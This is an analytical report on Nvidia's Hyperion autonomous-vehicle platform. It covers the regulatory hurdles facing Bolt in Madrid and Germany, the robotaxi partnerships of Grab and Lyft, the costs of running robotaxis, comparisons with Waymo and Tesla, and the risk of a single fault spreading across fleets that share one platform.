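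The EU adopted its first technical rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A manufacturer has to show, among other things, that the driving system can handle its intended conditions and stop the car safely when something fails. The regulation initially covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. At that rate, Lucid would need almost 17 years to supply 25,000 robotaxis of the same type. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted to allow larger numbers, which Bolt's plan requires.

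Approval of the vehicle is only part of what Bolt needs:

| What Bolt needs | Madrid | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test self-driving prototypes on public roads | Spain's traffic authority, the DGT | The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) |
| Approval of the finished vehicle | EU vehicle approval | EU vehicle approval, or an operating permit from the KBA |
| Permission for a driverless service area | Depends on Spanish rules for driverless traffic | The authority responsible under the law of each state |
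| Permission to carry paying passengers | Regional or local transport authorities | The local licensing authority |

Bolt's first step in Madrid probably involves only the first row. A person normally needs no self-driving permit to drive an approved car fitted with extra cameras. But Bolt needs regulators' consent even to collect data, which suggests that the cars will be prototypes or that Nvidia's software will do some of the driving.

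Kabanov said that the Region of Madrid was "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility". Regional support matters because Spain's regions license private-hire cars. These licences are usually called VTC, which stands for "passenger car with driver" in Spanish, so a driverless service does not fit them easily. The region cannot allow such a service on its own, though, because national authorities control vehicle approval and traffic law.

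Germany has had a law for Level 4 vehicles since 2021, which makes it an attractive second market. The law allows a car to operate without a driver in an approved area if a qualified "technical supervisor" can remotely switch off the driving system and authorise manoeuvres that the car proposes. Bolt would need enough supervisors for its fleet, and their number would affect whether the service made money. It would also need approval for each operating area, so a car approved for Berlin could not carry passengers in Munich without separate approval.

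## Grab and Lyft, which work with several suppliers

Nvidia's March announcement named Grab and Lyft alongside Bolt, which chose one driving system and plans to put it in several automakers' cars. Grab, a Singapore company that offers rides, deliveries and financial services across Southeast Asia, instead works with several robotaxi developers, each with its own driving software. So does Lyft, Uber's smaller American rival.

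Neither company yet offers driverless rides in a car clearly built on Hyperion. Grab comes closer with ten shuttles in a Singapore suburb, but these still carry safety operators. Lyft's driverless rides are in Waymo's cars.

### How a ride-hailing network adopts a vehicle platform

NVIDIA offers Hyperion to "mobility providers" as well as to carmakers. A ride-hailing network needs somebody else's car to use it, and can get involved in several ways:

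| What the network does | Example | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Offers another company's cars on its app | Lyft with May Mobility in Atlanta | Very little |
| Charges, cleans and repairs the cars | Lyft with Waymo in Nashville | A depot and its staff |
| Buys cars and runs them itself | Lyft's planned fleet from Tensor | The price of the cars |
| Buys a stake in a developer | Grab with WeRide, Momenta and May Mobility | Its investment |

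A network that lists May Mobility's cars without owning them has to accept the computer May Mobility chose. If it buys its own fleet, it can ask every supplier to follow the same reference architecture. Its depots could then stock fewer kinds of spare parts, and it might be able to change the driving software without replacing the cars.

Working with several developers protects a network if one of them fails. Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of offering driverless rides in a city by 2028. A network that relies on one of them has a 50% chance of having no robotaxis there. If the developers' failures are unrelated, a network that works with all three reduces that chance to 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Lyft temporarily lost a supplier in 2024, when Motional, which carried its passengers in Las Vegas, paused its service.

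The drawback of using several developers is that the network has to connect each one's cars to its app, and its staff have to learn to look after different vehicles. The developers also spread their risks by working with more than one network. Nvidia lists May Mobility, Momenta and WeRide among the companies working with Uber, so Grab's investments have not given it exclusive use of their software.

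### Grab's shuttles in Punggol

Grab is connected to Hyperion through WeRide, a Chinese developer. In September 2026, Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* described WeRide's GXR robotaxi as based on Hyperion and Thor, and said WeRide planned to bring it to Southeast Asia through Grab. Farizon, a Geely brand, builds the GXR. The same car could therefore count towards the Hyperion plans of Geely, WeRide and Grab, so a list of Nvidia's partners is a poor guide to the number of vehicles.

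Grab already uses ten GXRs in Punggol, a residential district in north-east Singapore. Nvidia's description suggests that these cars use the Thor computer, but it is about WeRide's plans for the region. Neither Grab nor WeRide appears to have said which computer the ten cars have.

Trials began in January 2026, and at an early stage had carried over 1,000 riders and covered 30,000 km. The service has grown since:

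| Date in 2026 | Different people carried | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | More than 9,000 | About 90,000 km |
| Mid-September | More than 12,000 | More than 110,000 km |

The September figures come from Yeo (2026), in *Grab to increase autonomous vehicle fleet to 50, eyes expansion beyond Punggol*. The totals count someone who tried the shuttle once the same as a daily rider, so they don't show how many residents depend on it. The fleet covered about 20,000 km in the seven weeks between the two updates, or roughly 40 km a day for each of the ten cars, which suggests light use.

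Grab's shuttles follow two fixed loops, routes 1 and 3. ComfortDelGro, a Singapore transport company, runs route 2 with vehicles from Pony.ai. Since Pony.ai has also designed its newest driving computer around Hyperion and Thor, using Nvidia's platform would not set Grab apart from its local competitor.

In a July survey by Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), 99% of about 900 respondents said they felt safe and would recommend the service, according to AsiaOne's *Grab to pilot direct route services for self-driving shuttles in Punggol* (2026). The respondents had chosen to take a free ride with a safety operator on board, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would pay for a ride or travel without an operator.

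Some riders wanted more direct trips and a choice of where to get on and off. In response, Grab planned an on-demand service in which passengers book a car between any two existing stops. It intended to open the service to the public in the fourth quarter of 2026 and charge for rides. The free trial rides were still running on 6 November, and Grab does not appear to have announced the start of fares since then.

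### Safety operators and the November incident

Grab plans to have 50 vehicles by about March 2027 and needs regulators' approval to use them outside Punggol. Grab's training arm and WeRide had certified 30 safety operators by September, six of whom can also work remotely. That is too few to put one in each of the 50 cars even for a single shift, so Grab must either train more people or get permission to run some cars without an operator on board.

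Safety operators in Punggol learn to drive from the left-hand seat, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), although cars in Singapore normally have the wheel on the right. They also report on how the vehicle performs.

On 5 November, one of Grab's shuttles failed to give way to a girl at a crossing. A video shows her waiting with a woman as the pedestrian light turns green. About five seconds later the girl starts to cross alone, looking back to wave goodbye, as the shuttle turns left across her path. The woman steps forward and holds her. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026) notes that the crossing was clear when the shuttle began its turn.

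The light was green for the pair, and a cautious driver would have allowed for a child stepping out, although some people who saw the video argued that a human driver might also have assumed the two were not going to cross. To be as cautious, the shuttle's software has to assume that a person standing still at a green pedestrian light may move at any moment. The safety operator could also have braked, but it is unclear from the video whether there was time. Grab said it was reviewing the incident with WeRide and the LTA, but they had not published a finding when AsiaOne reported the incident.

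Grab will also face competition from Waymo, the most experienced American operator. AsiaOne's *Waymo's driverless Jaguar fleet to hit Singapore roads in 2028* (2026) reports that Waymo will begin with manual driving in 2027 and aims to offer driverless rides through its own app a year later. If Waymo keeps to that schedule, Grab has until 2028 to establish its service. Government policy may limit how quickly either company grows, because the LTA has said it will not let self-driving vehicles spread faster than it can retrain and support the drivers they affect.

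### Momenta and May Mobility

Grab has invested in two developers besides WeRide. It bought a stake in May Mobility in late October 2025 and has taken one in Momenta, BYD's Chinese joint-venture partner.

Momenta's approach could suit Grab's poorer markets because it keeps the vehicle cheap. Many developers buy an ordinary car and add sensors and computers, which is expensive. Momenta uses the same sensor layout and basic software design for driver assistance and Level 4, so a carmaker can install the equipment on the production line. Zhang and Xing, in *Momenta Partners with Grab to Accelerate Autonomous Driving Deployment in Southeast Asia*, describe this as a way to reduce operating costs.

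The market-research firm ABI Research sees two further advantages. Momenta already collects data from driver-assistance cars, as Hyundai hopes to, and its end-to-end system, like Wayve's, should be easier to move between countries. But data from one country will be of limited use in another. A driver in Ho Chi Minh City deals with far more motorbikes than one in Munich, where Momenta planned to start a service with Uber in 2026.

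Dominic Ong, who runs Grab's self-driving work, said the partnership would help the company test a range of situations and find the best way to bring the technology into everyday transport. Grab and Momenta have agreed to explore services in the region, but they named no city, fleet size or launch date when they announced the deal.

Grab's three suppliers are less varied than they look, because WeRide, Momenta and May Mobility all use Nvidia's computers. Momenta develops its software on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX computers and DriveOS, and May Mobility also builds on the DRIVE platform. Grab can turn to Momenta if WeRide's software disappoints, but a fault in Thor or a chip shortage that held up WeRide could hold up the other two as well. That shared risk would make the 12.5% figure for the chance of all three failing too low. New American export limits on car chips could also affect both Chinese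 developers, WeRide and Momenta.

### Robotaxis where drivers earn little

A robotaxi saves the driver's pay but adds other costs, such as sensors, computers and remote staff. It is cheaper than an ordinary taxi only if

w × h > c

where *w* is what a driver earns per hour, *h* is the number of hours the car works in a year, and *c* is the robotaxi's extra cost per year. Suppose the extra cost is $20,000 and the car works 4,000 hours, or about 11 hours a day:

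| Driver's hourly pay | Pay saved in a year | Result after extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $60,000 | $40,000 cheaper |
| $5 | $20,000 | No difference |
| $2 | $8,000 | $12,000 more expensive |

These amounts are only illustrative, but they show why the same car can be worth running in Singapore and lose money in a poorer city nearby. Cleaning and remote monitoring cost less where wages are low, but imported chips and lidar don't. In the $2 city, the extra cost would have to fall by more than half, to below $8,000 a year.

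Grab's chief executive, Anthony Tan, says it will take "considerable time for the unit economics to reach parity with human drivers" (Ang, 2025, *Grab CEO Anthony Tan suggests drivers could upskill*). Unit economics means the cost and revenue of each ride. If Grab owned its robotaxis, it would also have to pay for them while they stood idle, a risk Bolt faces with its planned fleet.

Many of the region's passengers also don't travel by car. ABI Research found that motorbikes and other two-wheelers accounted for 70% of ride-hailing trips in Indonesia and 72% in Vietnam in the first half of 2025. Motorbikes are cheap and can get through traffic jams, so robotaxis would be a poor substitute for many of those trips. But car rides are a sizeable part of the market, and Grab depends on them more than its competitors do in most of the region's main countries. ABI Research thinks robotaxis could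 help Grab remain a premium service, especially against Vietnamese rival Xanh SM, which uses VinFast electric cars.

Grab's approach is to start where drivers are scarce. Its technology chief, Suthen Paradatheth, said self-driving vehicles are "really useful in supply-constrained markets" (Ang, 2026, *Grab bets on new delivery robots to fix Singapore’s ‘supply-constrained markets’*). He also mentioned passengers in remote places that drivers rarely visit.

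The argument works well for Singapore, where labour is scarce and expensive and all of Grab's ride-hailing trips are by car. It is weaker for remote places, which drivers avoid because there are few passengers. A robotaxi there would also spend much of its time waiting. In the formula, *h* should count only the hours of driving that a human would have been paid for. If that falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the robotaxi breaks even only where drivers earn $20 an hour.

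Tan has also suggested that drivers could become remote safety drivers, label data or install replacement lidars and cameras. That would give the drivers other work, but it wouldn't make rides cheaper. As with driverless buses, remote staff save money only if each looks after several vehicles.

Punggol is therefore a sensible place for Grab to start, but success there would not show that robotaxis can make money in Jakarta or Hanoi. Cheaper hardware or higher wages would improve their chances in those cities.

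### Lyft's robotaxi partners

Lyft has arrangements with at least four suppliers, which are at very different stages:

| Supplier | Place | Number of vehicles | Status | Known Nvidia computer in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Nashville | Depot planned for hundreds | Driverless rides on Lyft since September 2026 | None |
| May Mobility | Atlanta | Not published | Rides since September 2025, at first with safety drivers | Nvidia DRIVE |
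| Tensor | Europe and North America, cities not named | Hundreds reserved | Due from 2027 | Eight Thor chips |
| Baidu | Europe | Not published | Planned | None |

The entry for Baidu is based on Platform Aeronaut's *Lyft (LYFT)*, which summarizes what Lyft said at an investor conference in 2025. Lyft's purchase of Freenow, a European taxi app, gives it passengers and relationships with regulators in Europe.

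Waymo is the most important of the four for now. Since September, Lyft customers in central Nashville may get a driverless Waymo, which they can decline. Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive is responsible for charging, cleaning and maintaining the cars, from a depot near the airport that was due to open in the autumn (Tamburin and Muller, 2026, *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville*). Because the cars are expensive, Waymo benefits when Lyft's app keeps them busy and Flexdrive gets them back on the road quickly. In November, Lyft planned to enlarge the fleet and extend the service towards the airport (Tessier, 2026, *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo*).

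Nvidia claims that every major commercial robotaxi programme uses its technology for training, simulation, the car's computer or a combination of these. That seems to include Waymo, but Nvidia doesn't name it among the companies that use its hardware in their cars. The claim covers companies that train their software on Nvidia's chips but run it on another supplier's. Nvidia lists Tesla, for example, only for training.

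Nvidia describes May Mobility's cars in Atlanta as "powered by NVIDIA DRIVE". DRIVE is the name of Nvidia's whole family of automotive products, and Nvidia does not say the cars use Hyperion. May Mobility could be using a DRIVE computer with sensors it chose itself. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Lyft (2025) called the service "first steps in deepening our learnings", which suggests a small trial.

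### Lyft's plan for Hyperion

On the day of Nvidia's March announcement, Lyft (2026) published its own statement that it "plans to leverage" Hyperion as "a reference architecture for future autonomous fleet systems". Lyft did not name a vehicle, carmaker, number, city or date, or mention an order. In September, Nvidia still described the arrangement as a plan.

Most of Lyft's statement is about other uses of Nvidia's technology. Lyft wants to use Nvidia's data-centre chips and software to match riders with drivers, predict demand and find errors in its maps. These uses would improve its service even if it never bought a robotaxi. Siddharth Patil, the executive Lyft quoted, also spoke mostly about them.

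The closest thing to an order for cars with Nvidia chips predates the Hyperion plan. In October 2025 Lyft announced that it would deploy hundreds of robotaxis from Tensor, a spinout of the Chinese developer AutoX, starting in 2027 (Claims Journal's *Lyft Plans Fleet of Hundreds of Tensor Robocars Starting in 2027* (2025)). According to TTNews, Lyft had "reserved" the cars through affiliates, subject to regulatory approval, and the companies did not disclose the financial terms. Lyft may be able to cancel the reservation easily.

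Engadget's *Tensor's Robocar will be 'Lyft-ready' out of the factory* reports that Lyft's agreement with Tensor is its first to buy and run self-driving cars itself. VinFast will build the cars, called Robocars, in Vietnam. Tensor also plans to sell them to private owners, who could earn money by letting their cars carry Lyft passengers where Level 4 driving is available.

The Robocar uses Nvidia's chips but is a long way from the standard Hyperion design:

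| | Tensor Robocar | Hyperion 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Thor chips | 8 | 2 |
| Cameras | 37 | 14 |
| Radars | 11 | 9 |
| Lidars | 5 | 1 or 3 |

The Robocar's figures come from Lyft. Nvidia's hardware specification lists one lidar for Hyperion, but its September blog post lists three. The difference matters for safety because a car with three lidars could lose one and still rely on the others.

Tensor advertises more than 8,000 TOPS, which matches eight full-speed Thors at 8-bit precision. So much equipment makes the Robocar an odd model for a cheap shared platform. If Lyft later buys cars with the standard Hyperion design, they will probably come from another maker.

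The figure of 100,000 robotaxis comes from Uber's deal with Nvidia, which does not include Grab or Lyft. According to The Robot Report, Nvidia offered to help Uber reach 100,000 vehicles worldwide "over time", starting in 2027. Some web pages wrongly include Grab or Lyft in this rollout. For example, *Lyft joins 100,000-vehicle Nvidia Drive Hyperion rollout and adds Agentic AI* says the vehicles will arrive in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027.

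### What would change without the platform

Dropping Hyperion would affect the two companies differently, and abandoning Nvidia's chips altogether would affect them more:

| | Grab | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Hyperion design | WeRide might have to change the GXR | No current service would change |
| Without any Nvidia computers in its cars | All three developers would need another computer | Atlanta and the Tensor fleet would need another computer; Nashville could probably carry on |

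Grab itself can't remove Hyperion from a GXR. WeRide would have to adapt and retest its software for a different computer, and the LTA would probably want to examine the result. If the Punggol cars use Thor, replacing it could stop the service for months. Passengers would go back to buses and ordinary cars. Grab would lose time but little money, since the shuttles were still free in November. Its ride-hailing business, which relies on human drivers, brought in $317 million in the third quarter of 2025.

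Passengers would not notice if Lyft dropped its Hyperion plan now, because it has not yet ordered any cars that depend on it. Lyft would lose a possible way to standardise future fleets, but it would lose much more if Waymo left. Tamburin and Muller, citing the *Financial Times*, report that Waymo ended a three-year pilot with Uber in Phoenix earlier in 2026 and has discussed doing the same in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo also has other companies, including Avis and Moove, that can look after its cars.

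## Does a shared platform bring driverless vehicles sooner?

A carmaker that develops a Level 4 car from scratch has to choose a computer and several dozen sensors, connect them, and show that the car can cope when any one of them fails. Carmakers that do this separately repeat much of the same work, and Nvidia argues that Hyperion lets it do that work once for all of them.

The other benefits follow from that. Nvidia's tests of the common parts should count towards every customer's validation. Driving software written for one Hyperion car should need fewer changes to run in another, and developers should learn faster if many cars carry the same sensors. A carmaker too small to design its own chip, as BYD has, could still sell a self-driving car. When Nvidia announced more partners in June, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called Hyperion "a common level 4-ready foundation" that would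 take robotaxis "from pilots to everyday transportation at scale". Huang has since stepped down, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

### How much time the hardware saves

Suppose a Level 4 programme takes six years, including 18 months to choose and connect the hardware. If Hyperion removes two-thirds of the hardware work, the programme finishes a year earlier, but the other four and a half years stay as they were. The gain is smaller if the carmaker would have developed its software at the same time as the hardware.

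The Lucid Gravity robotaxi had its Thor computer about a year before its service is due to open, which suggests that hardware is often not what delays a project. Measuring how much time Hyperion saves would require comparing two similar programmes, one with the platform and one without. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### What safety evidence a new car can inherit

ISO 26262, the standard behind Nvidia's ASIL D certificate, lets a supplier develop a part before it knows which car the part will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions, for example that the car will provide steady power and will brake to a stop if the computer goes silent. Each carmaker then has to show that its own car meets those assumptions. Evidence about the common parts can therefore move from car to car, but evidence about the whole car mostly can't:

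| Evidence | What carries over | What the carmaker or developer must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and operating system | Most of the certification work | Checks that the car meets the supplier's assumptions |
| Sensors | Tests of each sensor on its own | Tests of blind spots, dirt and vibration where the sensors sit on this car |
| Simulation | The library of scenarios | The runs themselves, with this car's sensor positions, weight and brakes |
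| Backup steering and brakes | Little, unless the cars share those parts | Nearly all of it |
| Driving record | Some, if the software and the cars are similar | Road tests in the new car |
| Permits | Experience of the process | The application |

Potter reports that users of Halos SAFE, Nvidia's system for collecting safety evidence, work with shared scenarios and performance targets, so each developer doesn't have to invent its own. But a van and a small car may get different results on the same test. Nvidia acknowledges this problem in its legal text, which lists "unexpected loss of performance" when customers integrate its products into their systems as a business risk.

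The driving record matters most because it takes longest to build up. By the formula used for Wayve's cars, a developer needs about 3*N* kilometres without a serious crash to show that such crashes happen less than once in *N* kilometres. Suppose it has already driven *D* kilometres without one in another Hyperion car, and a regulator counts each of those as a fraction *w* of a kilometre in the new car. The distance still to drive is

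3N − wD

If *N* is 10 million, *D* is 20 million and *w* is one half, the developer still needs 20 million kilometres instead of 30 million. No regulator appears to have set a value for *w*. *w* should be low if the new car has different sensors, and even lower if the developer has retrained the software since the old car's record began.

### Moving software between models

Software is easiest to transfer between nearly identical cars, but the vehicles that use Nvidia's chips differ widely, as Tensor's Robocar and Geely's EVA Cab do. Nvidia advertises the freedom to adapt its design as a strength, but a carmaker that changes the sensors loses some of the benefit of a shared platform, because a neural network trained on one set of sensors may perform worse with another.

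Wayve's software already runs in two Nissan models and a Ford, so how easily software moves between cars depends on how the developer built it as well as on the platform. Autobrains' projects with VinFast and Uber would be a better test of Hyperion's contribution. If Autobrains needs much less time for the second car than for the first, that will support Nvidia's claim. Uber had not named a carmaker when it announced its project in June.

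### Who keeps the driving data

Nvidia's partners don't appear to pool their driving data. Hyundai is combining data within its own group, and Bolt says it will keep full control of its data. They have good reason to be careful, since a recording of a rare accident can help a competitor as much as the company that made it. But if ten companies with 10,000 cars each keep their recordings private, each has far less data to learn from than one company with 100,000 cars.

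Uber and Nvidia are building a "data factory" to find rare situations in fleet recordings, which is the closest thing to a shared data pool. Nvidia lists more than a dozen carmakers and developers working with Uber, but has not made clear whether all of them will contribute recordings or be able to use the shared ones.

Nvidia can still share some of what it learns through the models and datasets it publishes. Nvidia says that adding reasoning labels to a driving model's training data cut the model's average path error by 43%, from 2.08 to 1.18, on a difficult test the company did not name. The first Alpamayo model gained only about 12% from reasoning, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the test and the model. Neither result shows that cars will be ready to drive themselves sooner.

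### Waymo and Tesla

The two best-known American robotaxi companies design more of the system themselves. Waymo buys vehicles from carmakers but develops its own sensors and driving software. Tesla designs the car, its driving chip and the software.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| US cities with driverless rides | 15 | 8, plus the San Francisco Bay Area with supervising drivers |
| Vehicles | More than 3,600 (September estimate) | Total unknown; 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas |
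| Rides | More than 400,000 a week in February | Unknown |
| Autonomous distance | More than 200 million miles | More than 10 million miles, perhaps including supervised driving |

The figures for Waymo's cities and weekly rides come from *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The ride figure is out of date because it dates from when Waymo served only six metropolitan areas. Waymo opened to everyone in three of the newer cities, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). The fleet figure is the sum of Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, as reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

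In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg put Waymo's fleets in San Francisco and Los Angeles at more than 2,100 cars, so each car gave at most about 24 rides a day on average. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Hyperion would not reduce those empty miles, because they depend on where people want rides and where the cars are waiting.

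Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of the registered Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxis. Some of the others may not have entered service, or riders may not have come across them. Tesla also uses Model Y cars, which the Cybercab count excludes. Kothari lists the cities in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

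Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether its 10-million-mile total includes supervised trips. It probably does. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla had driven just over one million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by 2 December, its cars would have had to drive roughly six times as far each week as they did in August.

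Nvidia does not appear to have published a comparable count of driverless Hyperion cars. WeRide's GXR and Pony.ai's cars with its newest computer are the Hyperion cars most likely to be in service already. Both developers were running robotaxis before Nvidia introduced Hyperion 10 in late 2025, so their fleets are not evidence of how much time the platform saves a newcomer.

Waymo's lead doesn't prove that designing more in-house is faster, either. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020. If a carmaker adopted Hyperion in 2026 and had a driverless service by 2030, it would have taken less than half as long. But better AI and clearer laws would also have helped, and its driving software might come from a developer with years of experience.

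Cost is a better argument for sharing. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss came from the division's other businesses. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Few carmakers could spend on that scale. Hyperion could let more of them try, even if it doesn't help the first one finish sooner. They would still have to pay for the cars, the depots and the remote staff.

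### "Every major robotaxi program"

NVIDIA's September claim about "every major robotaxi program operating at commercial scale" includes companies that only train their software on its data-centre chips. The condition is easy to meet because much of the AI industry trains on those chips.

The claim shrinks as the definition narrows:

| What counts | What Nvidia's examples support |
|---|---|
| Training, simulation or the car's computer | Tesla, Zoox, Pony.ai and WeRide; Nvidia does not name Waymo or Baidu |
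| The car's computer | Zoox, Pony.ai and WeRide, but not Tesla |
| Hyperion | Pony.ai's newest computer and WeRide's GXR |

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox supports the case for Nvidia's chips because it uses them in its vehicles as well as for training and simulation. But Nvidia links Zoox to the wider DRIVE family, not to Hyperion. Waymo may well use Nvidia's chips somewhere in its development, but Nvidia gives no details to check. Nvidia's claim is good evidence that robotaxi developers buy from it, but does little to show that they need its vehicle platform.

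### More partners, but few dates

Nvidia has kept adding companies to the platform since March:

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer | June | Robotaxis in Taiwan, with Kaohsiung as an early city |
| VinFast | June | Level 4 vehicles for Southeast Asia, with Autobrains software |
| HUMAIN | June | Robotaxis in Saudi Arabia |
| Volvo Cars | October | Future cars that can handle complex routes from door to door |
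| Mercedes-Benz | October | An extension of existing work towards Levels 3 and 4 |
| Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles | October | A self-driving ID. Buzz van |
| Einride, a Swedish freight company | October | The next version of its software for driverless trucks |

Foxconn appears to be the only one of the seven with a public date for a passenger service on Hyperion. It plans to start in 2028 on routes between airports and cities, then add routes linked to Taiwan's high-speed railway. Mercedes-Benz was already a customer and uses Nvidia's driving software for Level 2 assistance in its CLA. The two companies are also working with Uber on a robotaxi based on the S-Class.

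Potter pointed out in the car magazine Motor1 that none of the European projects was yet running as a full commercial service and most still needed regulatory approval. The number of partners is therefore growing faster than the evidence that the platform helps them launch a service sooner.

### What Nvidia earns from cars

Nvidia's revenue gives another measure of adoption, though a rough one:

| Period | Automotive revenue | Total revenue | Automotive share |
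|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 25 January 2026 | $604 million | $68.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Year to 25 January 2026 | $2.3 billion | $215.9 billion | 1.1% |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Not published | $115.8 billion | Unknown |

Nvidia last reported automotive revenue separately in its January figures, which showed it up 6% from the same quarter a year earlier, while the company's total revenue rose 73% (NVIDIA, 2026). In May Nvidia moved automotive into a new category, Edge Computing, together with PCs, game consoles, workstations, robotics and telecoms equipment. That category brought in $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, about 7% of the total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell from Nvidia's results whether the March announcements led to more sales.

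The older figures mostly reflect driver assistance. Nio, a mid-sized Chinese carmaker with no robotaxi service, spent more than $300 million on Nvidia chips in 2024. If all those chips went into cars, Nio accounted for nearly a fifth of Nvidia's automotive revenue that year, which was about $1.7 billion.

Robotaxis would add little to Nvidia's automotive revenue even if they succeeded. Uber's 100,000 planned cars would need 200,000 Thor chips, which at an assumed $1,000 each would bring in $200 million over several years, compared with $2.3 billion of automotive revenue in one year. Low automotive revenue is therefore not evidence that Hyperion has failed, though it does mean that Nvidia's business doesn't depend on Hyperion's success. A developer's purchases of training chips probably count as data-centre revenue, which was about 93% of the latest total.

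### Dependence on one supplier

Carmakers depend on Nvidia much more than Nvidia depends on them. If Nvidia raised the price of Thor, delayed the next chip or lost permission to export to China, a carmaker could face a long and costly switch to another supplier. Cars bring in only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue, so it has less reason to put carmakers first when supplies are short.

Nvidia says the platform is modular and developers can use its tools alongside their own technology. That is true of the driving software, which several companies can supply, and of the sensors, since Nvidia lists Bosch, Hesai, Sony and ZF among the many companies in Hyperion's supply network. It is much less true of the chip and the safety software that runs on it. In June, Nvidia described itself as the only company that offers a Level 4-ready platform to the whole industry. BYD and XPeng show that a large carmaker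 can develop its own chip, but if Nvidia is right about the competition, a smaller carmaker could not get a complete platform from anyone else.

### One fault in many fleets

A shared platform can also spread a fault. Nvidia's main protection is backup equipment, which it says lets a car keep driving if a sensor or a computer part fails. This works well when parts fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two Thors has a chance *p* of 1 in 10,000 of failing on a given trip. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is *p*², or 1 in 100 million.

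Two identical chips with the same software can also fail for the same reason, such as a design error or a bad update. Engineers often model this with a number *β*, the share of failures that affect both parts at once:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + p²

If only 1% of failures affect both chips at once (*β* = 1%), the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in a million, roughly a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. A second Thor protects a car much better against one broken chip than against an error that both chips share. Nvidia's rule-based safety functions add some variety, but they run on the same computer.

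An error in Hyperion could affect Uber's cars in Los Angeles, Bolt's in Madrid and Isuzu's buses in Japan on the same day. Regulators might then stop all of them until Nvidia had fixed it. Waymo and Tesla face this danger within their own fleets, but a fault in Waymo's software would not stop Tesla's cars. If every robotaxi company in a city used Hyperion, a fault might leave passengers with no driverless alternative.

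Nvidia also points to independent inspection, large-scale simulation and continuous testing, all of which make an undiscovered fault less likely. A shared platform also helps, because a fault found in one fleet can lead to a fix for all the others. Sharing should make faults rarer as the fleets grow, but each one that remains could stop many more cars. To limit that damage, companies could install updates in a few cars first, keep an older version ready, and tell each other promptly about failures. Nvidia and its partners do not appear to have published a common arrangement for this.
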